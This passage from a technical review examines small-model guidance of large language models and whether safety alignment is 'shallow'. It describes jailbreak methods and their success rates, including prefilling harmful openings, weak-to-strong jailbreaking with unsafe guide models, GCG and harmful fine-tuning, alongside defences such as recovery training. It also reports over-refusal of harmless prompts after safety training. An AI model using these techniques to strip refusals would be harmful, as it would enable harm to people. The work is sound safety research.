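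The guide usually supplied about 10% of the words. On the open-ended instructions, its share was 5.5% for Gemma-2, 15.7% for Llama-2 and 17.9% for OLMo. Most of these words were formatting or transitions, such as "Great", "1." or "Here", while the base model wrote most of the facts and reasoning. Making the guide larger hardly helped, but making the base model larger helped a lot. Llama-2-7B-Chat could also guide Gemma-2-27B, which then solved 65.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 48.5% for Llama-2-70B-Chat.

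Fei and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the safety of answers to a set of harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. Nudging raised the base models' ratings to about the level of the large aligned models. They didn't test jailbreaks or prefilling, so the result covers only undisguised requests. They also warn that a small model trained to produce harmful content could nudge a large one in the same way.

Nudging did less well on Llama-3, whose small aligned model is better at mathematics than the large base model. The nudged 70B model solved 68.5% of GSM8K problems, fewer than its 8B guide solved alone.

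### Guides that make the target worse

*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) examined how often such failures happen. The study tested nudging with three guides of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each guide steered three base models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, one from each family, which made nine pairs. The study also included the aligned versions of the base models for comparison. The six benchmarks were GSM8K, MMLU, TruthfulQA, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, XSTest, and the harmful requests that Fei and colleagues had used.

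Results depended heavily on the choice of guide. On a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, the Llama-3.1-8B base model solved 11% alone, 27% with the Qwen guide and 59% with the Gemma guide. Some pairs did worse than the base model alone. Qwen guiding Qwen failed on all six benchmarks, while Qwen guiding the other families gave mixed results. Llama and Gemma guides succeeded about as often outside their own family as within it.

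The Qwen failures may have occurred because Qwen's base models need less guidance. When Hu and colleagues gave untuned models everyday instructions, Qwen3 base models wrote numbered lists in 38% to 40% of answers, compared with 9% to 10% for Llama-3, and repeated themselves much less. If a base model already writes like an assistant, a guide a fifth of its size has little to add and can still introduce mistakes.

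Gan and colleagues first suspected mismatched vocabularies. They measured how often the guide's suggestion was among the base model's 50 most probable tokens, and found no significant correlation with performance on any benchmark. The strongest of the six was −0.25. This rules out vocabulary overlap as a reliable predictor but not as a contributing cause, because with only nine pairs, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

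### What the intervention rate can establish

The intervention rate, the share of tokens that come from the guide, was a better predictor of performance. Pairs with higher rates did worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest but not on the other three benchmarks. Performance was generally poor when the rate exceeded about 20%.

Gan and colleagues explain this as a cascade. The guide supplies a wrong token, such as a plus sign where the calculation needs a minus, and the text becomes harder to continue sensibly. The base model's top probability then falls below the threshold more often, so the guide makes more bad suggestions.

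The correlation fits this account, but it would also appear without a cascade. When a task is hard for the base model, the model will be unsure more often and will also score worse, whatever the guide does. The nine pairs also aren't independent, since they reuse three guides and three base models. The paper reports no test for a cascade, such as changing one suggested word in an otherwise identical answer and checking whether the base model's uncertainty rises afterwards.

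Gan and colleagues tested a cap on guidance by rejecting all further suggestions once the guide had supplied 15% of the tokens. If too much guidance were the problem, this should have helped. Instead, GSM8K scores fell for all four pairs they tried. With Qwen guiding Gemma, the score fell from 54% to 46%. With Llama guiding Gemma, it fell from 67% to 58%, although the guide supplied only about 10% of the tokens on average. Perhaps the cap often took effect near the start of an answer, where a few nudges make up a large share of the text. The experiment suggests that a high rate of guidance is a symptom of a bad match between the models. But because the cap discards good and bad suggestions alike, the experiment can't show what removing only the bad ones would do.

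The 20% mark is a rough warning sign. On the full XSTest run, Llama guided Gemma at a rate of 22.9%, and the pair scored 90%, the best result in that comparison. Gan and colleagues recommend checking the rate on a small sample before using a new pair. Anyone who can score those sample answers would learn more from the scores, so the rate is most useful when scoring takes a lot of time or money.

### BlendIn

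Their remedy keeps nudging's trigger but replaces the takeover with a mixture. When the base model's top probability is below 0.4, BlendIn combines the two models' probabilities with SafeDecoding's mixing rule, giving the guide a weight of α and the large model 1 − α, and picks the highest-scoring token. Unlike SafeDecoding, it recalculates α at each position:

$$\alpha = \frac{m_{\text{guide}}}{m_{\text{large}} + m_{\text{guide}}} + 0.1\,p_{\text{large}}(t)$$

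Here *m* is each model's top probability and *t* is the guide's first choice. The first term gives more weight to whichever model is more confident. The second adds a small bonus when the large model also assigns *t* a reasonable probability. The software caps α at 1.

Suppose the basketball answer has reached "43", the total number of students, and the next token should be a minus sign. With invented probabilities:

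| Next token | Large model | Guide | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| + | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| students | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| all others together | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The weight is 0.45 / (0.35 + 0.45) + 0.1 × 0.15, or about 0.58. Nudging would insert the plus sign because it is the guide's most probable token. BlendIn picks the minus sign, which has a high probability under both models.

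The remedy fails if the guide is confidently wrong. If the guide gives 0.90 to the plus sign and 0.05 to the minus sign, α rises to about 0.74 and BlendIn picks the plus sign, by 0.70 to 0.13. The large model's top probability is below 0.4 whenever the rule applies, so when the two models share a vocabulary, BlendIn always picks the guide's first choice if the guide gives it at least two thirds of the probability. BlendIn can then differ from nudging only where the guide is unsure too.

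That may be why the gains are so small. The paper's headline improvement of up to 50% is a rise from 10 to 15 correct answers out of 100. On the full test sets, BlendIn and nudging had identical GSM8K scores for all three pairs, and the largest gain on any test was from 52% to 54% on XSTest, well within the margin of error.

The paper's numbers also conflict. Qwen guiding Llama scores 3% on the XSTest sample and 52% on the full set. That difference is far too large to be chance, so the researchers probably scored the two differently. For the same pair on GSM8K, BlendIn with default settings scores 29% in one table and 12% in another, both on the full test set. BlendIn seems to do little harm compared with nudging, but the evidence that it rescues bad pairs is weak.

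### Answers that don't stop

Gan, Li and Luo (2026) found another kind of failure in models trained for mathematics, programming or medicine. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, they used BlendIn to guide Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 79.0% without a guide to 27.7% with Qwen3-8B as the guide. Mathstral usually reached the right answer, but the guide then outweighed Mathstral's signal to stop, so the text ran on and the scoring program took a later number as the final answer.

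This matters less for reasoning than one might think from the accuracy figures. The correct number appeared somewhere in 89% of the guided outputs and 90.5% of the unguided ones. A person might well find the right answer in the output, but software that reads the last number would not. A Llama guide interfered with stopping just as often, in 99% of outputs, yet accuracy fell only to 76.1%, probably because its extra text less often ended in a different number.

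Gan and colleagues also argue that uncertainty is a poor trigger for safety, because a specialist model can write harmful text confidently. For example, a programming model trained on a lot of insecure code might never be unsure when writing it. In their test, the programming model wrote insecure code 18% of the time on its own, 17% with nudging and 18% with BlendIn. These results fit the argument, but they didn't measure how confident the model was when it wrote the insecure code. Their method, CREST, adjusts the model's internal activations when a partial answer looks unsafe, and it lowered the rate to 14%.

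Hu and colleagues found the opposite tendency in general-purpose models, where harmful requests produced more uncertainty than harmless ones. Uncertainty may therefore work better as a trigger for guidance in a model that hasn't specialised in the kind of content requested.

### Steering at a few chosen positions

Hu and colleagues use a different measure of uncertainty, the entropy of the token distribution:

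$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Nudging's trigger depends only on the top token. If that token has a probability of 0.4, the entropy is about 0.67 when a single rival has the other 0.6, and 2.1 when ten rivals share it equally. (In the first case the rival would be the top token, so nudging would see 0.6.)

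They trained a value model, a network that predicts from an unfinished answer how good the finished one will be, and used it in place of a small aligned model. At chosen positions, the software raises the probability of tokens with high predicted value. They compared choosing the positions by entropy, by position in the answer, by the model's attention patterns, and at random. Entropy worked best overall, and random choice always did worse than entropy, so the benefit doesn't come only from steering less. The best entropy threshold was close to 1.0 for most models and tasks.

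Steering every token sometimes worked less well than steering selectively. With Qwen3-4B, GPT-4o rated helpfulness 7.17 out of 10 for the untuned model, 7.18 when the value model steered every token, and 7.69 when it steered selectively. On harmful requests, steering every token scored slightly higher, with 9.56 against 9.34 for selective steering. Selective steering doesn't replace safety training for every model. It raised the Llama-3.2-3B base model's rating on harmful requests from 1.53 to 5.33, far short of the aligned version's 9.04.

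Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, also insert words at high-entropy positions, but they use the gradient of a reward model instead of a small aligned model. The gradient indicates which replacement word would raise the reward most. They try several insertions and keep the continuation with the highest reward. In their tests, entropy was a better trigger than the top probability, which nudging uses, and the method's gains were especially large under prefilling attacks.

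### Trusting a guide only when it is certain

All these triggers depend on the large model's uncertainty. In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) look at the guide's uncertainty instead. Their guide is a tiny network with 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects each token the large model proposes. They found that its entropy was often close to ln 2, the maximum for a choice between two options, which means it gave accepting and rejecting nearly equal probability.

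TUSA multiplies two numbers. The first measures the guide's confidence as ln 2 minus its entropy, so a 50–50 verdict scores zero and a 95–5 verdict scores about 0.49. The second measures how rare the proposed word is, so "the" scores near zero and "trafficking" scores high. The guide's verdict counts only if the product is high compared with its recent average. This rule removed about half of the guide's interventions. Placing the same number of interventions at random positions gave worse results on all three safety benchmarks.

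Compared with guidance at every token, the gains were mainly in helpfulness. The paper reports that TUSA improves "safety preference" by up to 15.6%, but that figure is an average of helpfulness and harmlessness on a safety benchmark. In that case, TUSA won on helpfulness by 36.2 points and lost on harmlessness by 5.5. (Each margin is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost, as judged by two automatic scoring models.) On harmlessness, TUSA lost to constant guidance in eight of nine comparisons across three Mistral models but won five of six across two Llama models. Skipping guidance when the guide is unsure evidently makes answers more useful, but on some models it also lets more harmful text through.

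### Few changes and early changes

Changing 10% of a 200-token answer means changing 20 tokens. These could be the first 20, or one in every ten throughout. Both patterns are sparse, but a defence that guides only the opening would cover all the changes in the first case and very few in the second.

Hu and colleagues found that high-entropy positions were mostly near the start of the answer for harmful requests but spread more evenly for ordinary instructions. When they steered only a small share of tokens on harmful requests, choosing the earliest ones worked about as well as choosing by entropy. Steering by position further into the answer soon stopped helping, and it made answers to ordinary instructions worse. Nudging's numbered steps and transitions also recur throughout an answer, so the low share of words it replaces isn't evidence that alignment affects only the opening.

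The few changes also don't always fall where the base model is unsure. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. With a training method called DAPO, the positions that changed most included many where the original model had been confident, while with another method, SimpleRL, the large changes were more concentrated where it had been unsure. A guide triggered by uncertainty could therefore imitate SimpleRL better than DAPO, even if both changed equally few tokens.

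## How many tokens deep safety training reaches

Several of the methods so far change only the start of an answer and rely on the rest to follow from it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that ordinary safety training works in much the same way. They call a model's alignment shallow if training has changed the base model's distribution mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. A deeply aligned model could refuse even after starting a harmful answer.

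The distinction comes from the way probabilities multiply along an answer. If *x* is a harmful request and *h* a harmful answer with first token *h*₁, then

$$\pi(h|x) = \pi(h_1|x) \times \pi(h_{>1}|x, h_1)$$

Suppose a base model starts to comply with harmful requests 50% of the time and, once it starts, finishes the harmful answer 80% of the time. It then produces harmful answers 40% of the time. Safety training could cut the chance of starting to 0.1% and leave the chance of finishing unchanged. The model would then produce harmful answers 0.08% of the time and pass almost any ordinary test. But someone who can supply the first token can make the model start every time, which raises the rate of harmful answers to 80%.

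Qi and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, using HEx-PHI's 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The aligned versions' refusals were very uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

### Refusal prefixes on base models

In the first experiment, they fixed a refusal prefix at the start of a model's answer and let the model continue. These are the shares of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful, in per cent:

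| Model | No prefix | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, aligned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-7B, aligned | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the best prefix, a model with no safety training comes close to an aligned one on this test. Base models learn from ordinary writing that text opening with a refusal rarely then supplies what it refused. A bare apology worked less well, leaving about 14% of answers harmful, because almost anything can follow an apology. Chawla and colleagues' fixed refusal opening had a similar effect on the newer Llama-3.1-8B base model.

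The experiment shows that training could get a near-perfect safety score just by making a few opening words more likely. To find out whether Meta's and Google's training took this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the models' distributions directly.

### Measuring the difference at each token

They took a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions, written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5, and had the base and aligned models predict it one token at a time. At each position *k* they computed

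$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot|x,h_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot|x,h_{<k})\big)$$

and averaged it over the answers. In both model families the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on.

While developing weak-to-strong jailbreaking, Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern between Llama-2-7B-Chat and an unsafe version of itself, averaged over 500 samples, with or without an adversarial prompt. More than half of the two models' ten most probable tokens were the same, and the overlap increased as the text got longer. Since most of the unsafe model's top tokens were already in the safe model's top ten, steering only had to reorder tokens that were already plausible under the safe model.

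Llama-2-13B-Chat diverged more from the unsafe 7B model than the 7B chat model did. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the stronger model resists harmful requests better. But some of that gap would probably appear on any text, because the two 7B models are more closely related to each other than to the 13B model.

A KL curve measures how much two models' predictions differ, but not what the difference means. Suppose an aligned model opens with "Certainly" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and the base model does the reverse. The divergence is 1.76, though the choice of word has no bearing on safety. Suppose instead that, partway through a harmful answer, the base model has a 0.1% chance of breaking off into a refusal at each token and the aligned model has a 5% chance. If nothing else differs, the divergence is only 0.15. Yet over 50 tokens the aligned model would break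 off 92% of the time and the base model 5% of the time. The curve can therefore be low late in a harmful answer even if the aligned model usually breaks off.

Part of the early peak in a comparison with a base model must also come from chat training changing how a model opens all its answers, including harmless ones. Proxy-tuning changed the most tokens near the start even on mathematics problems.

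The text given to the models matters just as much. After "I cannot", a base model and an aligned one are both likely to continue refusing, so the divergence is small even if the aligned model is perfectly safe. Low divergence on harmful text is more worrying because it means the aligned model continues much as the base model would. Harmful text suited Qi and colleagues' purpose, but its drawback is that an aligned model would almost never write it unprompted.

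### Prefilling

Qi and colleagues tested directly whether aligned models recover from a harmful opening by prefilling their responses with the first tokens of the same harmful answers and having them continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never produced harmful output when it chose its own opening, but did so 42.1% of the time after five prefilled tokens, 51.5% after ten and 57.0% after 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, as the KL curve would suggest.

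The remaining 43% may not be evidence of deeper safety. Without a prefix, the base model wrote harmful answers to only 68.6% of these instructions, so even a complete loss of safety training wouldn't have produced a rate of 100%. The rate also depends on how researchers sample and judge the answers. Wang, Zhu and Cheng ran much the same test on the same model with Qwen-max as the judge, and got 33% to 35%.

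Newer models have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled 25 tokens of harmful answers to AdvBench requests. Refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% on a range of models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted longer prefills, but its refusal rate was below 25% after 100 tokens. (They counted a refusal only if a refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a model that changed the subject counted as a failure.) Struppek and colleagues tried many kinds of prefill on the largest models of recent open-weight families. Some kinds worked consistently, while others did poorly on most families, so a model that resists one kind of prefill may still comply after another.

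### Why training might stop early

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then refuses to finish it. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, but once nearly all its answers to harmful requests open with a refusal, there are few others to score. If the model starts to comply once in 10,000 attempts, 10,000 training samples contain one chance to penalise what follows. The score is already close to its maximum, so training does little to change the later tokens.

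Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that more training of the same kind wouldn't help. The proof splits an answer's harm into the changes each token makes to its expected harm. Suppose the expected harm is 0.3 before the first word, 0.9 after "Sure" and 1 after the next sentence. It can't change after that, so later tokens contribute nothing to the training signal, and the model never learns to stop. The conclusion depends on when harm counts as settled. If a grader scored half-finished instructions as less harmful than complete ones, the model would still have something to learn at later positions.

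*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* gives a more mechanical reason. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that process them receive corrections from the whole answer, while the last tokens affect only their own predictions. But the same is true of pretraining, and base models still learn to predict the end of a long text well, so something specific to refusals must also contribute.

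### Learning dynamics

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes a candidate. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already knows how to continue it, so training has nothing to correct. The paper calls a base model autoregressively consistent on a set of texts if, for any small ε, there is a position *t*_c after which

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\,|\,x, y_{\le t}) > 1-\epsilon$$

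Once a response has begun, the model becomes almost certain of each next token. Supervised training raises a target token's logit in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the token already has. It therefore raises the logit of a refusal word at *p* = 0.1 90 times as much as that of a later word at *p* = 0.99.

The main theorem extends this to many steps of supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation. It assumes that the base model is consistent on both refusals and harmful answers, that its logits and probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, and that the total amount of training is limited. Under these conditions, the distributions at late positions stay within a chosen distance of the base model's. The theorem also assumes that training succeeds on the opening tokens, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning from a reward.

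The weak point of this assumption is that it requires near-certainty. The paper measured the probabilities that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models gave to the actual next tokens of refusals and harmful answers. These probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. The paper argues that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would be acceptable, and claims that its results support only a "soft" version of the assumption.

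That is a large concession, because the proof works through the bound

$$\|A_t\|_F^2 < 2\epsilon$$

where *A*ₜ describes how much each token's probability responds to each logit. At a probability of 0.5, ε is 0.5 and the bound is 1. Every possible distribution satisfies that, so the bound no longer rules anything out. The permitted amount of training shrinks as well. The theorem requires

$$K\eta G \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_0+\varepsilon_2}-\sqrt{\epsilon_0}}{c}$$

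where the left side is the furthest that *K* training steps can move the parameters, ε₀ is the initial uncertainty, ε₂ is the allowed change in the late distributions and *c* is a constant. For an allowed change of 0.01, the limit is about 14 times tighter at ε₀ = 0.5 than at ε₀ close to zero. At the measured probabilities, the late distributions stay put largely because the theorem allows so little training.

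The underlying idea may still be right. A word with probability 0.5 does get a weaker push than one with probability 0.1, and the idea also leads to a prediction that shallow alignment alone does not. If models extend whatever text comes before, they should also continue harmful text placed in the middle of a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B did so more than 75% of the time.

### Training a model to recover

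If the gap is in the data, the obvious remedy is to add what is missing. Qi and colleagues built 256 recovery examples, each consisting of a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the refusal after reading the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer:

$$\min_\theta\; 0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r\,|\,x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y'\,|\,x')\big]$$

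Half the time *k* was zero, which makes an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The refusal can therefore begin in the middle of a sentence, which reads oddly, so neither human writers nor the model itself would have supplied such examples. The second term covers harmless instructions *x*′ with the original model's own answers *y*′, to keep its other behaviour unchanged.

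GPT-4 judged these attack success rates, in per cent:

| Attack | Test set | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG | HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG | AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

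The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in harmful answers, which Qi and colleagues present as a sign of deeper alignment. Some rise was inevitable because the model was trained on such text. The drop in GCG's success rate is better evidence, because that attack changes only the prompt and the training contained nothing like it. GCG still worked on nearly a fifth of requests.

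Recovery training works deeper into a response than the original model's safety training, but its effect fades. Zhang and colleagues found that after 500 tokens of harmful text, a Gemma-2-9B model with this training refused between 47% and 61% of the time on four sets of requests, compared with 0% to 1.3% for the ordinary version. It also refused slightly fewer harmless XSTest questions (12.8% against 14.0%), so the extra depth didn't come from refusing everything.

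It also depends on where the harmful text appears. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* trained three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and attacked each with 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text. These are the ranges of attack success on HEx-PHI, in per cent:

| Training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text within a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84 | 77–86 |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 4–21 | 18–34 |
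| Recovery from harmful text within a refusal | 7–21 | 3–6 |

For the last version, the researchers tried 32 positions in each refusal and trained on the one where the model most favoured a harmful continuation. The paper describes the transfer from the second kind of training as poor, but it still prevented at least 60% of the successes at every length, which is a lot for an attack that wasn't used in that training. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

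The models may also detect far more than their output shows. Chat software inserts a special marker where the assistant's turn begins, and safety training has taught the model to decide there whether to refuse. Zhang and colleagues put that marker into the middle of an unfinished answer and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contained a refusal, the software stopped the answer. Otherwise, it discarded them and resumed the original answer. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. In open models, simple classifiers reading the activations at the inserted marker told harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy, but they were less accurate when reading the activations at the answer's last token.

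A KL curve doesn't show any of this, because it compares predictions only at the positions of the ordinary text. However, the signal doesn't necessarily come from safety training, since the classifiers also worked almost perfectly on a DeepSeek model that refused much less reliably when the marker appeared. Models may learn to recognise harm mostly outside safety training, and safety training may teach them where to act on it.

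### Protecting the first five tokens

When fine-tuning weakens an aligned model's refusals, the change is again concentrated at the start of the response. Qi and colleagues tracked a harmful fine-tuning run on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that the first few tokens had the largest errors and gradients, and that their distributions shifted most. Within a few updates, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%.

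They therefore tried the opposite of recovery training, and tied down the opening while leaving the rest free. Their fine-tuning loss multiplies the usual gradient at position *t* by

$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\right)$$

where both probabilities depend on the request and the text so far. The weight starts at 1, when the two models are the same, and shrinks as fine-tuning makes a token more likely than it was in the aligned model. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Suppose fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1. At β = 2 the weight is 0.0002, so learning has practically stopped. At β = 0.1 it is 0.77, and training goes on almost as normal.

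Across three fine-tuning attacks, the constraint reduced attack success from 80–91% to 5–11% on Llama-2 and from 82–84% to 2–9% on Gemma. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, while constrained fine-tuning raised it only to 3.2%. With the constraint, most task scores stayed within two points of those from ordinary fine-tuning, but Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

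The large effect of just five tokens is good evidence that safety alignment is shallow, meaning that it depends mostly on the first few tokens of a response. The constraint preserves this shallow alignment but doesn't deepen it, so a jailbreak that prefills the opening of a response should work as well as before. The defence also requires a company to control the fine-tuning, because anyone with the model's parameters can use the ordinary loss instead.

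### Late-2026 methods with different KL curves

Curves reported for two recent methods lack the usual peak at the start of the response. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models, whose written-out reasoning can itself contain harmful detail. It uses reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o as the grader, to reward the model for identifying harmful intent in its reasoning, keeping both reasoning and answer harmless, making the two agree, and offering something useful in the answer. To protect other abilities, it removes from each safety update any component that would worsen performance on reasoning problems.

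On a 7B DeepSeek model, the share of safe responses to WildJailbreak requests rose from 53.2% to 98.4%, as judged by Llama Guard. Average scores in mathematics, coding and knowledge fell by less than a point, although the score on one of the two coding tests fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Over-refusal was a bigger problem. Even after training meant to prevent it, the model refused 22% of harmless prompts, up from 5% before any safety training.

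Sun and colleagues report that the KL divergence between their safety-trained model and its base stayed high throughout responses in a safety dataset and low on general data. They interpret this as deep alignment. But their "base" is the reasoning model just before safety training, which could already follow instructions, so the curve isn't comparable with one measured from a pretrained model. They also don't say whether the responses were harmful or safe. Their method trains the model to reason about harmful requests in a new way, from assessing the risk to suggesting an alternative. On text in that style, the divergence would stay high for as long as the reasoning lasted, whether or not the model could recover from a harmful start. Prefilling the response with a harmful opening would test this directly, but their jailbreak tests (GCG, PAIR, TAP and PAP) all work by changing the prompt.

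Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a few early tokens decide the answer and try to make good use of them. Their model first writes a line assessing what the user wants, then a line with a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then a reply. They built the training conversations from requests already known to be harmful or harmless, so a simple rule can reward the correct decision without a judge. The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages.

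With gpt-5-mini as the judge, average safety on five multi-turn test sets rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B. Llama still failed about four times in ten on conversations written by human attackers. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% on Qwen3.

Ma and colleagues compared the trained model with an untrained one given the same instructions to assess and decide. The divergence between them was spread over the positions where the assessment normally goes, peaked near where the decision usually appears, and then faded. This is hard to interpret because both models were given a reply that the original model had written without those instructions, so the text contained no assessment or decision.

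The four curves differ in almost everything except the formula:

| Study | Models compared | Text they read | Where the divergence is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Aligned and pretrained | Harmful answers | First few tokens |
| Zhao and colleagues | Aligned and made unsafe | Answers to malicious and general questions | Early, then falling |
| Sun and colleagues | Reasoning model after and before safety training | Responses in a safety dataset | Throughout |
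| Ma and colleagues | Trained and untrained, both told to decide first | The original model's replies to attacks | Up to the usual place of the decision |

Ma and colleagues' other experiments are more informative because they test the effect of changing the decision. When the decision was forced to "refuse", even the untrained models gave a safe reply every time. Forcing "comply" made the untrained models unsafe, but the trained models remained much safer, so the training had evidently affected the reply as well as the decision.

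They then forced a refusal decision and prefilled the start of a harmful reply after it. A handful of prefilled tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model lost its safety gradually as the prefill grew longer, but the trained Qwen3 model did little better than the untrained one. The method therefore deepened safety much more in Llama than in Qwen3, which would be difficult to guess from the KL curve.

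Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who can write only the user's messages, which rules out prefilling and guidance by a small model. No other method for deepening safety training, including Qi and colleagues' recovery training, has a published result against such guidance either. The closest test is Rachidy and colleagues' attack on a Llama-2 model with recovery training. The attack succeeded far more often than prefilling alone, probably because it also suppresses refusal words.

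## Does successful guidance show that alignment is shallow?

If two small models can add or remove a large model's refusals without touching its parameters, it is tempting to conclude that safety training barely changed the large model. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The log-ratio between a small aligned model and its base version approximates what alignment does to a large model.
2. Adding that log-ratio to a large model's predictions, or subtracting it, changes whether the model refuses.
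3. Therefore alignment made only a superficial change to the large model.

### How far the premises hold

In logits, the claim that a small pair can stand in for a large one is

$$z_{\text{large, aligned}} - z_{\text{large, base}} \;\approx\; z_{\text{expert}} - z_{\text{anti-expert}}$$

up to a constant. The main evidence is proxy-tuning's benchmark scores, which closed 88% of the gap to direct tuning. But similar scores don't require similar logits. Nudging worked on OLMo even though its small and large aligned models often preferred different words.

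The most successful attack doesn't test this claim. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking reached a 99% success rate with an expert deliberately trained to be unsafe, so its log-ratio reflected that training as well as the reversal of the developer's training. With an ordinary base model as the expert, which comes much closer to testing the claim, the success rate was at most 40%.

The second premise is true of Llama-2 and less reliably true of newer model families. But failed guidance isn't a sign of deep training, as it should be if successful guidance were a sign of shallow training. The original weak-to-strong attack succeeded less than 30% of the time on gpt-oss-120b, yet prefilling 25 tokens cut refusal rates in OpenAI's gpt-oss below 10%. A model can therefore resist one pair of guide models even if its safety training mostly protects the start of its response.

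### How little intervention is enough

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that guidance can undo only superficial changes. That is false. Let *p* be any model's token distribution and *q* any distribution we would like instead. With *q* as the expert, *p* as the anti-expert and α = 1, the rule gives

$$p \times \frac{q}{p} = q$$

so a perfect guide can turn any model into any other, however thorough its training, as long as *p* gives no needed token a probability of zero. Real guides are far from perfect, but they can still force very unlikely tokens, such as the four hash signs in proxy-tuned mathematics answers.

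What matters, then, is how little intervention is enough. KL divergence gives a lower bound. Suppose a model answers some request harmfully with total probability *P*(*H*). Of all the distributions that give a harmful answer every time, the closest to the model's own keeps only the harmful answers and rescales them. Its divergence from the original is

$$\ln\frac{1}{P(H)} = \ln\frac{1}{P(\text{start})} + \ln\frac{1}{P(\text{finish}\,|\,\text{start})}$$

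Two hypothetical models each start to comply 0.1% of the time. Once the first model starts, it finishes the harmful answer 80% of the time. The second has a 5% chance of breaking off at each of the next 50 tokens, so it finishes only 7.7% of the answers it starts.

| | Shallow training | Deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence needed to force the start | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Further divergence needed to force the finish | 0.2 | 2.6 |
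| Harmful answers if a guide forces only the start | 80% | 7.7% |
| Harmful answers if a guide forces every step | 100% | 100% |

Guidance strong enough to control every token jailbreaks deeply and shallowly aligned models alike, so its success doesn't show which kind a model is. Both weak-to-strong jailbreaking and emulated disalignment steer throughout the answer. In the weak-to-strong attack, the guides' influence faded after the opening, but this shows only that the two small models' predictions became similar, not what the large model would have done if the steering had stopped.

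Experiments that intervene briefly and then let the model continue on its own are much better evidence of whether alignment is shallow. Two examples are prefilling and the experiment in which Chawla and colleagues replaced the guide with a fixed refusal sentence.

### Acting early

People use "shallow" for at least four properties of a change: it acts early in the answer, it affects few positions, it transfers between models, or it is easy to reverse. A change can have one of these properties without the others. The change made by training a model in mathematics has all four to some extent.

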